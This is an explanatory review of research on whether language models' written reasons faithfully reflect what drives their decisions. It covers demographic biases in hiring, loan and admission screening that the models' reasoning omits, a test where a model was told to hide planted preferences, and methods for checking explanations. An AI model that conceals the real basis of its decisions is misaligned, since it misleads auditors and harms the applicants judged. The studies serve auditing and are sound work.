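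The gaps grew when the prompt named the company and its location and described its culture with text from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 with particular instructions. All the gaps that emerged favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference.

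Models also favored candidates with ties to the historically Black colleges. To check whether race was the cause, and not prestige or region, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activity. From a separate set of synthetic texts, they computed the average difference in activity between texts about Black and white people, which gives a direction u associated with race. They did the same for gender. While a model processed a résumé, they shifted its activity v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

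v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

This typically reduced the gap between the colleges to less than 2.5 points. Because the race direction did not come from texts about these colleges, race is probably the main explanation for the gap. The direction may also carry other associations, however.

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them. If 5% of such cases included an acknowledgment, the chance of finding none in 63 would be about 4%.

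The prompts may have contributed to this omission. They instructed the model not to let demographics influence the decision, so a rationale that cited race would have shown that the model had violated the instructions. Without those instructions, the rationales could mention race more often.

### Searching for omitted attributes automatically

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the search for attributes that nobody has listed. They define an unverbalized bias as a concept that significantly shifts a model's decisions in one direction but that its reasoning rarely cites. They use "bias" descriptively, so a legitimate factor can also qualify. The method needs only the model's responses and works as follows:

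1. **Propose concepts.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 texts, without the model's decisions, and suggests concepts that might sway a biased person.
2. **Write paired edits.** GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
3. **Check the edits.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept. The concept survives only if at least 75% of the pairs change little or nothing else that could matter.
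4. **Drop concepts that the model openly uses.** GPT-5-mini reads the model's reasoning on the original applications. If more than 30% of the responses cite a concept as a factor, the concept is out.
5. **Compare the decisions.** The model decides on both versions of each application. If it cites the concept in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, the concept is out.
6. **Test what remains.** McNemar's test checks whether the flips favor one version. The threshold is stricter when there are more concepts to test, and the sample grows in stages until the result is clear or the applications run out.

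The edit check removed 235 of 556 concepts. It removed résumé length, for example, because the longer versions contained more accomplishments, so preferring them could have been reasonable.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students (1,500 synthetic applications). They found 52 unverbalized biases, with shifts of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every gender bias favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored the minority group. They also found biases that a demographic audit would have missed, such as a preference for loan applications in a formal tone.

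In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that listed him as Caucasian, and its written reasons were that the income was implausible for a janitor and suggested fraud. It approved the version that listed him as African American, describing the same figure as "a strong income level".

To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants. When they also told it to hide the preference, the method found 34 of 40 planted biases. When they told it to state the preference openly, the method correctly excluded all 40.

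### Testing a sentence about religion

McNemar's test compares two decisions about the same case and ignores the cases where they agree. Suppose two versions of a loan application differ in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Let b be the number of applications that the model approves only with a minority religion, and c the number that it approves only with the majority religion. If religion made no difference, b and c should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

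McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With this edit, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues report a p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,500 applications. They don't give the number of decisions that flipped in each direction, but it can be estimated from these figures. Flips in favor of the minority religion outnumbered flips against it by about 0.037 × 2,500 = 92.5. The p-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 24.1, so the total number of flips is about 92.5² / 24.1 = 355, or roughly 224 in favor and 131 against.

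The actual counts may be smaller. The paper marks this test as having stopped early, and the published confidence interval is too wide for 2,500 applications. Another of Claude's loan results has an equally wide interval and used 1,490 applications. If this test used the same number, the same arithmetic gives about 126 flips in total, with 55 more in one direction than the other.

Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, well below the 30% threshold. The other 87.6% did not necessarily hide religion's influence, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness and collected one response per version, so some decisions would have flipped even without an edit. If chance produced 131 flips in each direction, religion caused only about 92 of the 355, and leaving it out was accurate in the rest. In the case most favorable to the model, the roughly 44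 flips where it cited religion were all among those 92, so it cited religion in nearly half of the flips that religion caused. With the smaller sample, this upper limit would be about 28%.

Decisions can flip by chance very often. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on hiring. Its measure of changes to the shortlist ranged from 24.5% to 50.0% for demographic edits and was 29.6% when the model was rerun on the same material. An auditor should therefore run the unedited applications twice and compare the changes caused by edits with those between the two runs. A single pair with opposite decisions, like the janitor's, can illustrate a bias but isn't enough to establish one.

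### What the models did cite

The 52 findings come from a much larger set of candidates, most of which the method excluded because the models cited them. For the six models other than xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Arcuschin and colleagues publish the outcome for every combination of model and concept:

| Task | Combinations | Cited too often | No significant effect | Unverbalized bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
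| Hiring | 540 | 354 | 165 | 21 |
| Loans | 912 | 773 | 122 | 17 |
| Admissions | 474 | 427 | 36 | 11 |
| All | 1,926 | 1,554 | 323 | 49 |

About 81% of the combinations were excluded because the concept appeared in the model's reasoning, and only 2.5% were classified as unverbalized biases. Claude was the only one of the seven models with a result on religion. The other six, including Grok, were excluded from that comparison because religion appeared too often in their reasoning.

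These figures suggest that written reasons sometimes reveal what influenced a decision, but they don't show that models usually disclose a bias. Many of the excluded concepts were ordinary grounds for a decision, such as seniority, which there is no reason to conceal. Living near the job raised a candidate's acceptance rate by 20 points for one model, and its reasoning cited location in every case where the decision flipped. In 875 of the 1,554 exclusions, the model cited the concept so often on the original applications that nobody tested the concept's effect. The software that detected citations also sometimes counted a passing mention of ethnicity or religion as a reason.

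Whether a model's reasoning mentions a factor also depends on the task. English proficiency was an unverbalized bias for three models in lending. But in a later hiring test, where it shifted decisions by 21.5 points, the reasoning mentioned it 79% of the time.

### Silence and mentions as evidence

An explanation that doesn't mention religion is weak evidence that religion played no part in the decision, because a model that uses religion will often not cite it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that religion affected a particular loan decision, and suppose the model would cite religion in 12.4% of the decisions that religion affected and in no others. If the explanation doesn't mention religion, the probability falls only from 20% to 18%. If the model never cites the attribute, as in the 63 hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined, an omission leaves the probability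 at 20%, and reading more of the model's explanations would not change it.

A rationale that mentions the attribute is more useful to an auditor than one that omits it, because it identifies something specific to edit. In one test, race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses to the original student applications, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. Grok inferred from one applicant's first name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". This gives an auditor good reason to change the name and check whether the decision changes.

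Mentioning an attribute in a rationale does not show that it affected the decision. GPT-4o always cited what the men at the bake sale were doing, although this hardly affected its answers. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographic details as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", but they may still have affected its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a citation, so their method can exclude a concept that the model uses while claiming to ignore it. Grok showed no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because its reasoning mentioned so much, so this result is not evidence that its decisions were fair.

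### Tests on newer models

Demographic bias in hiring decisions has changed across model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of job postings each. OpenAI's models favored white candidates by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* also found no significant demographic effect on the scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna or the steadier GPT-6.1 Sol, but warns that unstable results can hide a bias.

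The direction of the bias also depends on the setting. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on their résumés for Singapore and found that the models favored those with languages, hobbies and other markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Auditors should therefore test for bias in both directions.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model that reasons at length before answering was no more likely than an ordinary one to mention biases that arise without a planted hint. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases in loan decisions, and the two models cited nearly the same share of significant effects, 97.0% and 97.2%. Reasoning models did have an advantage with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in earlier research that Arcuschin and colleagues cite. They acknowledged the hint in 59% of cases,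 compared with 7% for other models.

Reasoning can also make decisions less stable. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, switched reasoning on and off in three open models. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default from short profiles, and each profile had a twin with a different sex or race. These are the results for 41,404 pairs:

| | Same prediction for both twins, with reasoning | Different predictions, with reasoning |
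|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for both twins, without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different predictions, without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 differences and created 3,508, raising the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%. McNemar's test rules out chance as the explanation. But the gap in positive predictions between the groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. Many of the new differences must therefore have canceled out, which suggests instability more than a consistent preference for one group. The researchers turned off random sampling, but a long chain of reasoning may still diverge after any small change in the text. A control with a harmless edit that leaves sex and race unchanged would show how much of the increase is due to those attributes.

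Some of the reasoning was openly biased, as in a pair of profiles Pan and colleagues show where the model's written reasoning is gendered. But looking only for such statements would miss other cases. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 reasoning chains from five models and found that explicit statements of gender bias were only one of several behaviors associated with biased answers.

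Newer reasoning models rarely give biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.30% for Qwen3-14B with a simple prompt and 0.16% with a prompt that guided its reasoning, though most of the remaining errors followed the stereotype. But when the text contained the answer, the guided prompt raised the error rate from 11.06% to 29.15%, and most errors in such cases were refusals to choose. Matton and colleagues found similar caution in the bake-sale question, but in *BiasTrace* it made the answers worse.

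*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to Matton and colleagues. On 100 of Turpin and colleagues' questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.73 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.62 for Gemma 4 12B. The older models had similar scores, but Luo and colleagues measured causal effects differently, so the numbers don't show whether faithfulness has improved. In Qwen3.5-27B, 12 concepts had much more influence than their citation rates implied, and 25 had much less.

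They also tested whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an edited question:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain was 0.05 for Qwen3.5-27B, meaning its explanations eliminated only about 5% of the predictor's errors. The gains for the other two models were 0.01 and 0.10.

Luo and colleagues propose making the model's decision match its explanation. Their software prompts the model for an answer and an explanation, deletes every concept that the explanation doesn't cite, and prompts it again in a new conversation. If a résumé screener doesn't cite gender, it makes its second decision from a résumé with gender removed. On Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the number of strongly influential but rarely cited concepts from 12 to 6. It did not reduce the number on Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different concepts each time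 it answered the same question, so the software deleted different information on each run. The method also depends on a second language model to find and delete the right concepts, including proxies for gender such as a women's college.

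## Whether a model can name the words behind its own label

A written reason is hard to check because it can refer to almost anything. An auditor can ask a prompted model the narrower question of which words in the text decided its label. Wang and colleagues had language models pick the words behind a hate speech label, and the models did poorly when their picks were compared with a list of identity terms. A more common check is to change the words a model names and see whether its label changes too.

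### Three requests and how to check them

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, illustrate their prompts with a one-sentence review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose a model labels it negative. The auditor can then make any of three requests:

| Request | Possible answer | The answer passes if the new label is |
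|---|---|---|
| List the words that decided the label | dull, predictable, failed, engage | "unknown", after software blanks out these words |
| Redact the words that decided the label | The movie was REDACTED, REDACTED, and REDACTED to REDACTED the audience. | "unknown" |
| Rewrite the review so that the label flips | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | "positive" |

The auditor submits the changed text in a new conversation. In the original conversation, the model might return the opposite label only because someone had just asked for it.

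Madsen, Chandar and Reddy developed this set of checks for language models in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). The checks allow the answer "unknown" because models often refuse to choose a sentiment when the important words are missing. Other researchers count any change of label as a pass.

A model can pass the test without explaining much. Redacting the whole review would remove the label but wouldn't show which words mattered. The rewrite in the table keeps only "the", "movie", "was" and "and", so a flipped label doesn't show whether "dull" mattered more than "predictable". Researchers therefore often limit the number of changed words or measure how close the new text is to the old one.

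The checks also test only the words a model names. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because of both "wonderful" and "Spielberg". If the model changes "wonderful" to "tedious" and the label flips, the rewrite passes without any mention of Spielberg. Blanking out "wonderful" is a stricter test, because the name may be enough to keep the label positive. If it is, the check fails, and the auditor learns that something else in the review matters, but not what.

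### Early results

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested written explanations by adding words to the input. If adding "barely" before "failed" changes the label to positive, the new explanation should mention "barely"; otherwise, the test counts it as unfaithful. In the worst combination of model and dataset, a helper model trained to find such words exposed an unfaithful explanation for 46.38% of the texts. When words found by random insertion were also counted, the highest figure rose to 59.04%. Because the helper searched for words that would change the label, these figures don't measure how often explanations of ordinary texts are unfaithful.

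*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, with 20 insertions per text. Each insertion places an adjective before a randomly chosen noun or an adverb before a verb.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ask whether such tests measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can show that its explanations and labels are consistent, but not how it reached the labels. This limit also applies to lists, redactions and rewrites.

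Madsen and colleagues tried all three requests on five models from 2023, using only texts that the models had classified correctly. No request worked best everywhere. On film reviews, rewriting was most faithful for Llama 2, listing for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon model. The larger Llama 2 model's lists were faithful on two of the other tasks but not on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference. The researchers point out that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, since another prompt might have produced a better explanation. They still consider failures a serious problem, because an ordinary user asks once and may believe the answer.

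### Larger models are better at flipping their own labels

Kalyvas and colleagues tested rewriting on ten newer models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models classified film reviews and sentence pairs, then tried to flip their own labels with as few changes as possible. The table shows how often they succeeded on the film reviews, in percent:

| Model | Rewrite requested in a new conversation | Rewrite requested in the same conversation | Rewrite after listing the important words |
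|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 |
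| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 |

Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in model size. On film reviews, most of the increase occurred among the smaller models. Llama's rate in new conversations rose by 36 points from 3 to 8 billion parameters, but by less than 3 points from 8 to 70 billion.

The researchers conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But larger models also write better. A model that classifies reviews much as people do, and can write a convincing positive review, will flip its own label even if it has no information about how it chose the first one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and would still call such an explanation faithful. Testing whether a model's rewrites flip another model's labels as often as its own would help to separate self-knowledge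 from writing skill.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of a model's edits fell within passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. On film reviews, the share averaged 33% for the smallest Llama model and 50% for the largest. Asking a model to list the important words before rewriting gave the highest share in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

The published figures show mixed effects from listing the words first, although the paper says that doing so also makes the rewrites less faithful. Compared with a plain request in a new conversation, listing first raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits in human-marked passages rose from 43% to 60%, while the success rate fell by almost 10 points, so an auditor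 who judged those explanations by their resemblance to human ones would have chosen the prompt with the lower success rate.

### Using a rewrite to choose the words

A rewrite may also help a model produce a better list, because comparing the two texts shows what changed. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (Tan, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 reviews from each of three collections. In one setup, the model listed the most important words directly. In another, it first rewrote the review to have the opposite label, then compared the two texts and chose the words.

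To score a list, software masks the chosen words in the original review. The model fills the gaps so as to reverse the sentiment, and then classifies the result. The score is the percentage of reviews whose label flips:

| Reviews | Average length | Words chosen | Llama 3 70B, direct list | Llama 3 70B, with rewrite | GPT-4o, direct list | GPT-4o, with rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11 words | 1 | 82 | 82 | 69 | 69 |
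| Short film reviews | 18 words | 1 | 70 | 71 | 62 | 69 |
| Long film reviews | 213 words | 3 | 65 | 70 | 44 | 46 |
| Long film reviews | 213 words | 5 | 72 | 75 | 68 | 70 |

The rewrite helped slightly or made no difference. With 100 reviews per collection, most of the gaps are five reviews or fewer, so some could easily be due to chance.

The scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison to randomly chosen words. When the models could replace three words in an Amazon review, they flipped at least 93% of the labels, but replacing any three words in an 11-word review leaves plenty of room to write the opposite opinion. Llama's higher scores don't necessarily mean its lists were better either. Tan and colleagues think its labels were easier to change than GPT-4o's.

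The method's main attraction is that it needs few calls to a language model. The researchers estimate that LIME or SHAP would need 100 to 1,000 calls for each text, while asking the model to list the words directly can take just one.

### Explanations of correct and incorrect labels

An explanation might look different when the label is wrong, which would help an auditor decide which labels to review. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written explanations with the word scores of a separate word-count classifier. For each text, this classifier supplied the five words that most supported its label and the five that most opposed it. The table shows the average percentage of those words that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation:

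| Texts | Supporting words, correct label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, correct label | Opposing words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people, companies, films and so on | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| News articles | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Film reviews | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing words in all three collections. Patil warns against treating this as a measure of faithfulness, because the words come from an outside classifier. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could produce the same pattern. The method section defines "supporting" and "opposing" relative to the label the outside classifier chose. Suppose that classifier correctly labels a review negative and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it positive because of the word "masterpiece". "Masterpiece" then counts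 as an opposing word, although a faithful explanation would cite it.

DeepSeek-R1 also seems to have depended little on the outside classifier's words. Patil measured its accuracy on the news articles as 84.7% with no words deleted, 84.75% with the top supporting words deleted, and 85.37% with random words deleted. The gap between explanations of right and wrong labels may still help find errors, but a developer who has the outside classifier could also look for texts where the two models disagree.

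### Training a model to name the right words

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to answer all three requests better. They used occlusion to find the word in each text that most raised the probability of the model's own label, because nobody can write the correct explanations by hand. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate", and the training answers would then be "hate" for a list, the sentence with "hate" blanked out for a redaction, and "I love waking up early" for a rewrite.

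The researchers trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples for each task and form. They mixed in 10,000 of its original training examples so that it would not lose other abilities. They then tested one-word explanations on new texts. An explanation passed if it changed the model's label. These are the percentages for the larger version, before and after training:

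| Task | List | Redact | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
| Topic of news headlines | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases across both versions of the model. Training on the correct labels for the texts, without explanations, mostly had little effect or lowered the rate, so extra training on the task does not explain the gains.

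The low rates for lists are partly due to the test itself. On a sample of the training tweets, even the words that occlusion selected changed the larger model's label only 30.4% of the time. With two possible labels, the word that lowers the label's probability most will flip the label whenever any single word can, so no one-word list could have done much better than 30%. By that standard, the trained model's 25.5% looks quite good. In the other 70% of tweets, the remaining words were evidently enough to support the same label.

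Some of the improvement carried over to situations outside the training. Models trained on lists for tweets also gave more faithful redactions and rewrites for tweets, and their lists improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines. Training on redactions or rewrites did not reliably help with other tasks. When the larger model could list any number of words, its pass rate for tweets was 43.5%, up from 23.4%.

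The models may have learned which kinds of words usually pass the test instead of learning to introspect. Doi and colleagues argue that the models weren't using a fixed trick, because the words they cited changed with the task. The model cited words like "hate" and "not" for tweets, but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. This rules out a memorised list, but a sensible guess about which words matter for each task would produce the same result.

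In a harder test, a researcher could make the label depend on a planted, meaningless word that nobody could guess, then check whether training on ordinary texts makes the model more likely to name that word. Success would be much better evidence that such training could help an auditor find spurious cues.

### Training classifiers on human rationales

Researchers can also train a classifier on human rationales, hoping that it will rely less on spurious cues if it learns which reasons people consider good.

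Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) used human-written explanations to train six fairly small models to give a label followed by an explanation. For one pair of sentences, the explanation was that a family could not be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner at the same time. They measured the models' reliance on cues with 333 sentence pairs in which a word such as "sleeping", which usually signals a contradiction, pointed to the wrong label.

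Explanations helped some models when training data were scarce and tended to hurt when data were plentiful. With 1,000 training pairs, they raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 model on these difficult pairs by 3.6 points, from 47.6%. With 10,000 pairs, they lowered the accuracy of a small BART model by 4.5 points, from 71.1%. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. Results on a second task, answering common-sense questions, were less consistent.

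To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers shuffled them so that each was attached to the wrong pair. With 1,000 training pairs, the correct explanations raised a larger BART model's accuracy on the difficult pairs by 2.0 points, and the shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. The benefit therefore did not come merely from having the model write more.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, used highlighted words instead of sentences. Like Kennedy and colleagues, they added a term to the training loss, but theirs penalises mismatches between the model's attention and the words people highlighted. As a control, they replaced those words with the same number of random ones, chosen from the rest of the text where possible. On ordinary datasets for sentiment, hate speech and political stance, random words often improved performance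 about as much as human rationales did. The researchers suspect that the extra term mainly adds noise, which keeps a model from memorising a small training set. In support of this, training with either human-chosen or random words slowed memorisation when the labels were random.

They then planted a cue in 500 film reviews. In a quarter, half or three quarters of the reviews, they changed the punctuation so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative reviews had question marks. They tested the classifiers on reviews with the opposite punctuation and on unmodified reviews. The table gives BERT's F1 scores, using squared differences to measure the mismatch:

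| Share of training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No attention training | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Opposite punctuation | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Opposite punctuation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | Opposite punctuation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

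Here human rationales did better than random words, even though the random selection also excluded the planted punctuation. But they did not stop BERT from relying on the punctuation. When three quarters of the training reviews contained it, BERT learned enough from genuine evidence to classify unmodified reviews well, yet still followed misleading punctuation almost every time. Attanasio and colleagues' reward for spreading attention, which needs no human rationales, did not help with this cue.

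DeBERTa, a more recent model, was less susceptible to the cue even without attention training. With half the reviews modified, its F1 on reviews with the opposite punctuation was 0.16. Attention training with human rationales raised this to 0.45 at best, but random words did just as well with the same loss function. Whether human rationales have an advantage therefore depends on the model and the loss function.

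The trained models' SHAP scores did not move towards the human rationales, even where the attention weights did. A developer who saw only the new attention weights would have overestimated how much the classifier had changed.

### Do faithfulness tests suit self-explanations?

Most of these checks assume that changing an important word should change the label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, for three reasons:

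- Language models can give different labels and explanations when run twice on the same input.
- A trivial change, such as a missing comma, can alter the label. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that the deleted word mattered.
- A model may keep its label after every relevant word has gone, because it relies on general knowledge or guesses from what remains. Odd-looking text may also make it refuse to answer.

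The first two problems make the tests noisy, but researchers can measure the noise by repeating runs and making harmless edits for comparison. The third is harder to fix. If a review still gets the label "negative" without "dull" and "predictable", the model may have named the wrong words, named two real influences but missed a third, or guessed. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged label can be a sign of an unfaithful explanation, so their objection is strongest against treating every failed check as proof of one.

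They propose judging explanations also by whether they help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a measure that doesn't involve deleting words. A second model, the predictor, is given the first model's label for one case and predicts the first model's label for a similar case. Like Luo and colleagues, they measure an explanation's gain, the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes.

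The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Most cases were real records put into words, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Part of the benefit could come from any sensible explanation of the label. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from other model families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were better in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack, but the difference is small, since the replacements provided roughly 90% of the gain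 in each family.

The researchers also estimated how much randomness limits the results. A predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall from a perfect score, but less than half. Estimating this limit is a better response to unstable outputs than giving up the measurement.

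Even so, between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men.

Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Luo and colleagues found similarly low gains on questions about social groups. In the income task, however, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in sex or race did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mainly because models have trouble describing how they use complicated evidence, rather than because they hide social bias.

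## What people conclude from rationales

Mayne and colleagues used language models to read explanations, but auditors, moderators and recruiters are usually people. A person who reads a rationale may notice that the classifier relies on a bad cue, lose trust in the classifier, or make fairer decisions with its help. These effects are easy to confuse, but experiments show that none of them reliably leads to another.

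### Noticing a cue and distrusting the classifier

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports the best-known experiment with human readers, which used photographs. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training images, all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to call any animal in snow a wolf.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier of wolves and huskies. Eight predictions were correct, one was a husky in snow labeled as a wolf, and one was a wolf without snow labeled as a husky. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME marking the parts that had influenced each prediction.

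| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Students who distrusted the classifier did not always mention snow, and some who mentioned snow still trusted it. Before seeing the explanations, at least five students distrusted the classifier without mentioning snow, perhaps because they had seen two errors in ten predictions. Afterwards, at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier. Some of the change may also have come from thinking about the same images twice, since no group saw the images again without explanations.

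In the same paper, researchers asked people without machine learning training to compare the two newsgroup classifiers, the original and the version without many of the suspect words. Each person saw highlighted words from both classifiers side by side, for no more than six posts, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four versions of the test, which had 100 people each. Most audits are harder than this, because an auditor often has only one classifier to look at. When Adebayo and colleagues later asked people to rate a single faulty image classifier, heat maps made participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject it.

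### Highlighted words and fairer decisions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also measured what people did with a classifier's advice. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone saw the classifier's recommendations, and two-thirds also saw words highlighted by LIME.

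The highlights came from two simple classifiers with separate vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies for which both classifiers made the same recommendation, so participants got the same recommendations with different reasons. The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed a stereotype, as the classifiers labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

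Participants rated the fairness of a classifier's procedures from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 among those who saw job-related words and 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. This difference is reasonable, because only one of the procedures relied on gendered words. But the higher rating doesn't indicate fairer results, since both classifiers made the same stereotyped errors.

People who saw gendered words highlighted also rejected the advice more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points. But these people were no better at choosing which advice to reject. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant. Following the advice every time would have given 57.1%.

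Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings had rejected 52% of the classifier's recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. They rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations. The ratings came after the decisions, so people may also have called the classifier unfair because they had disagreed with it so often.

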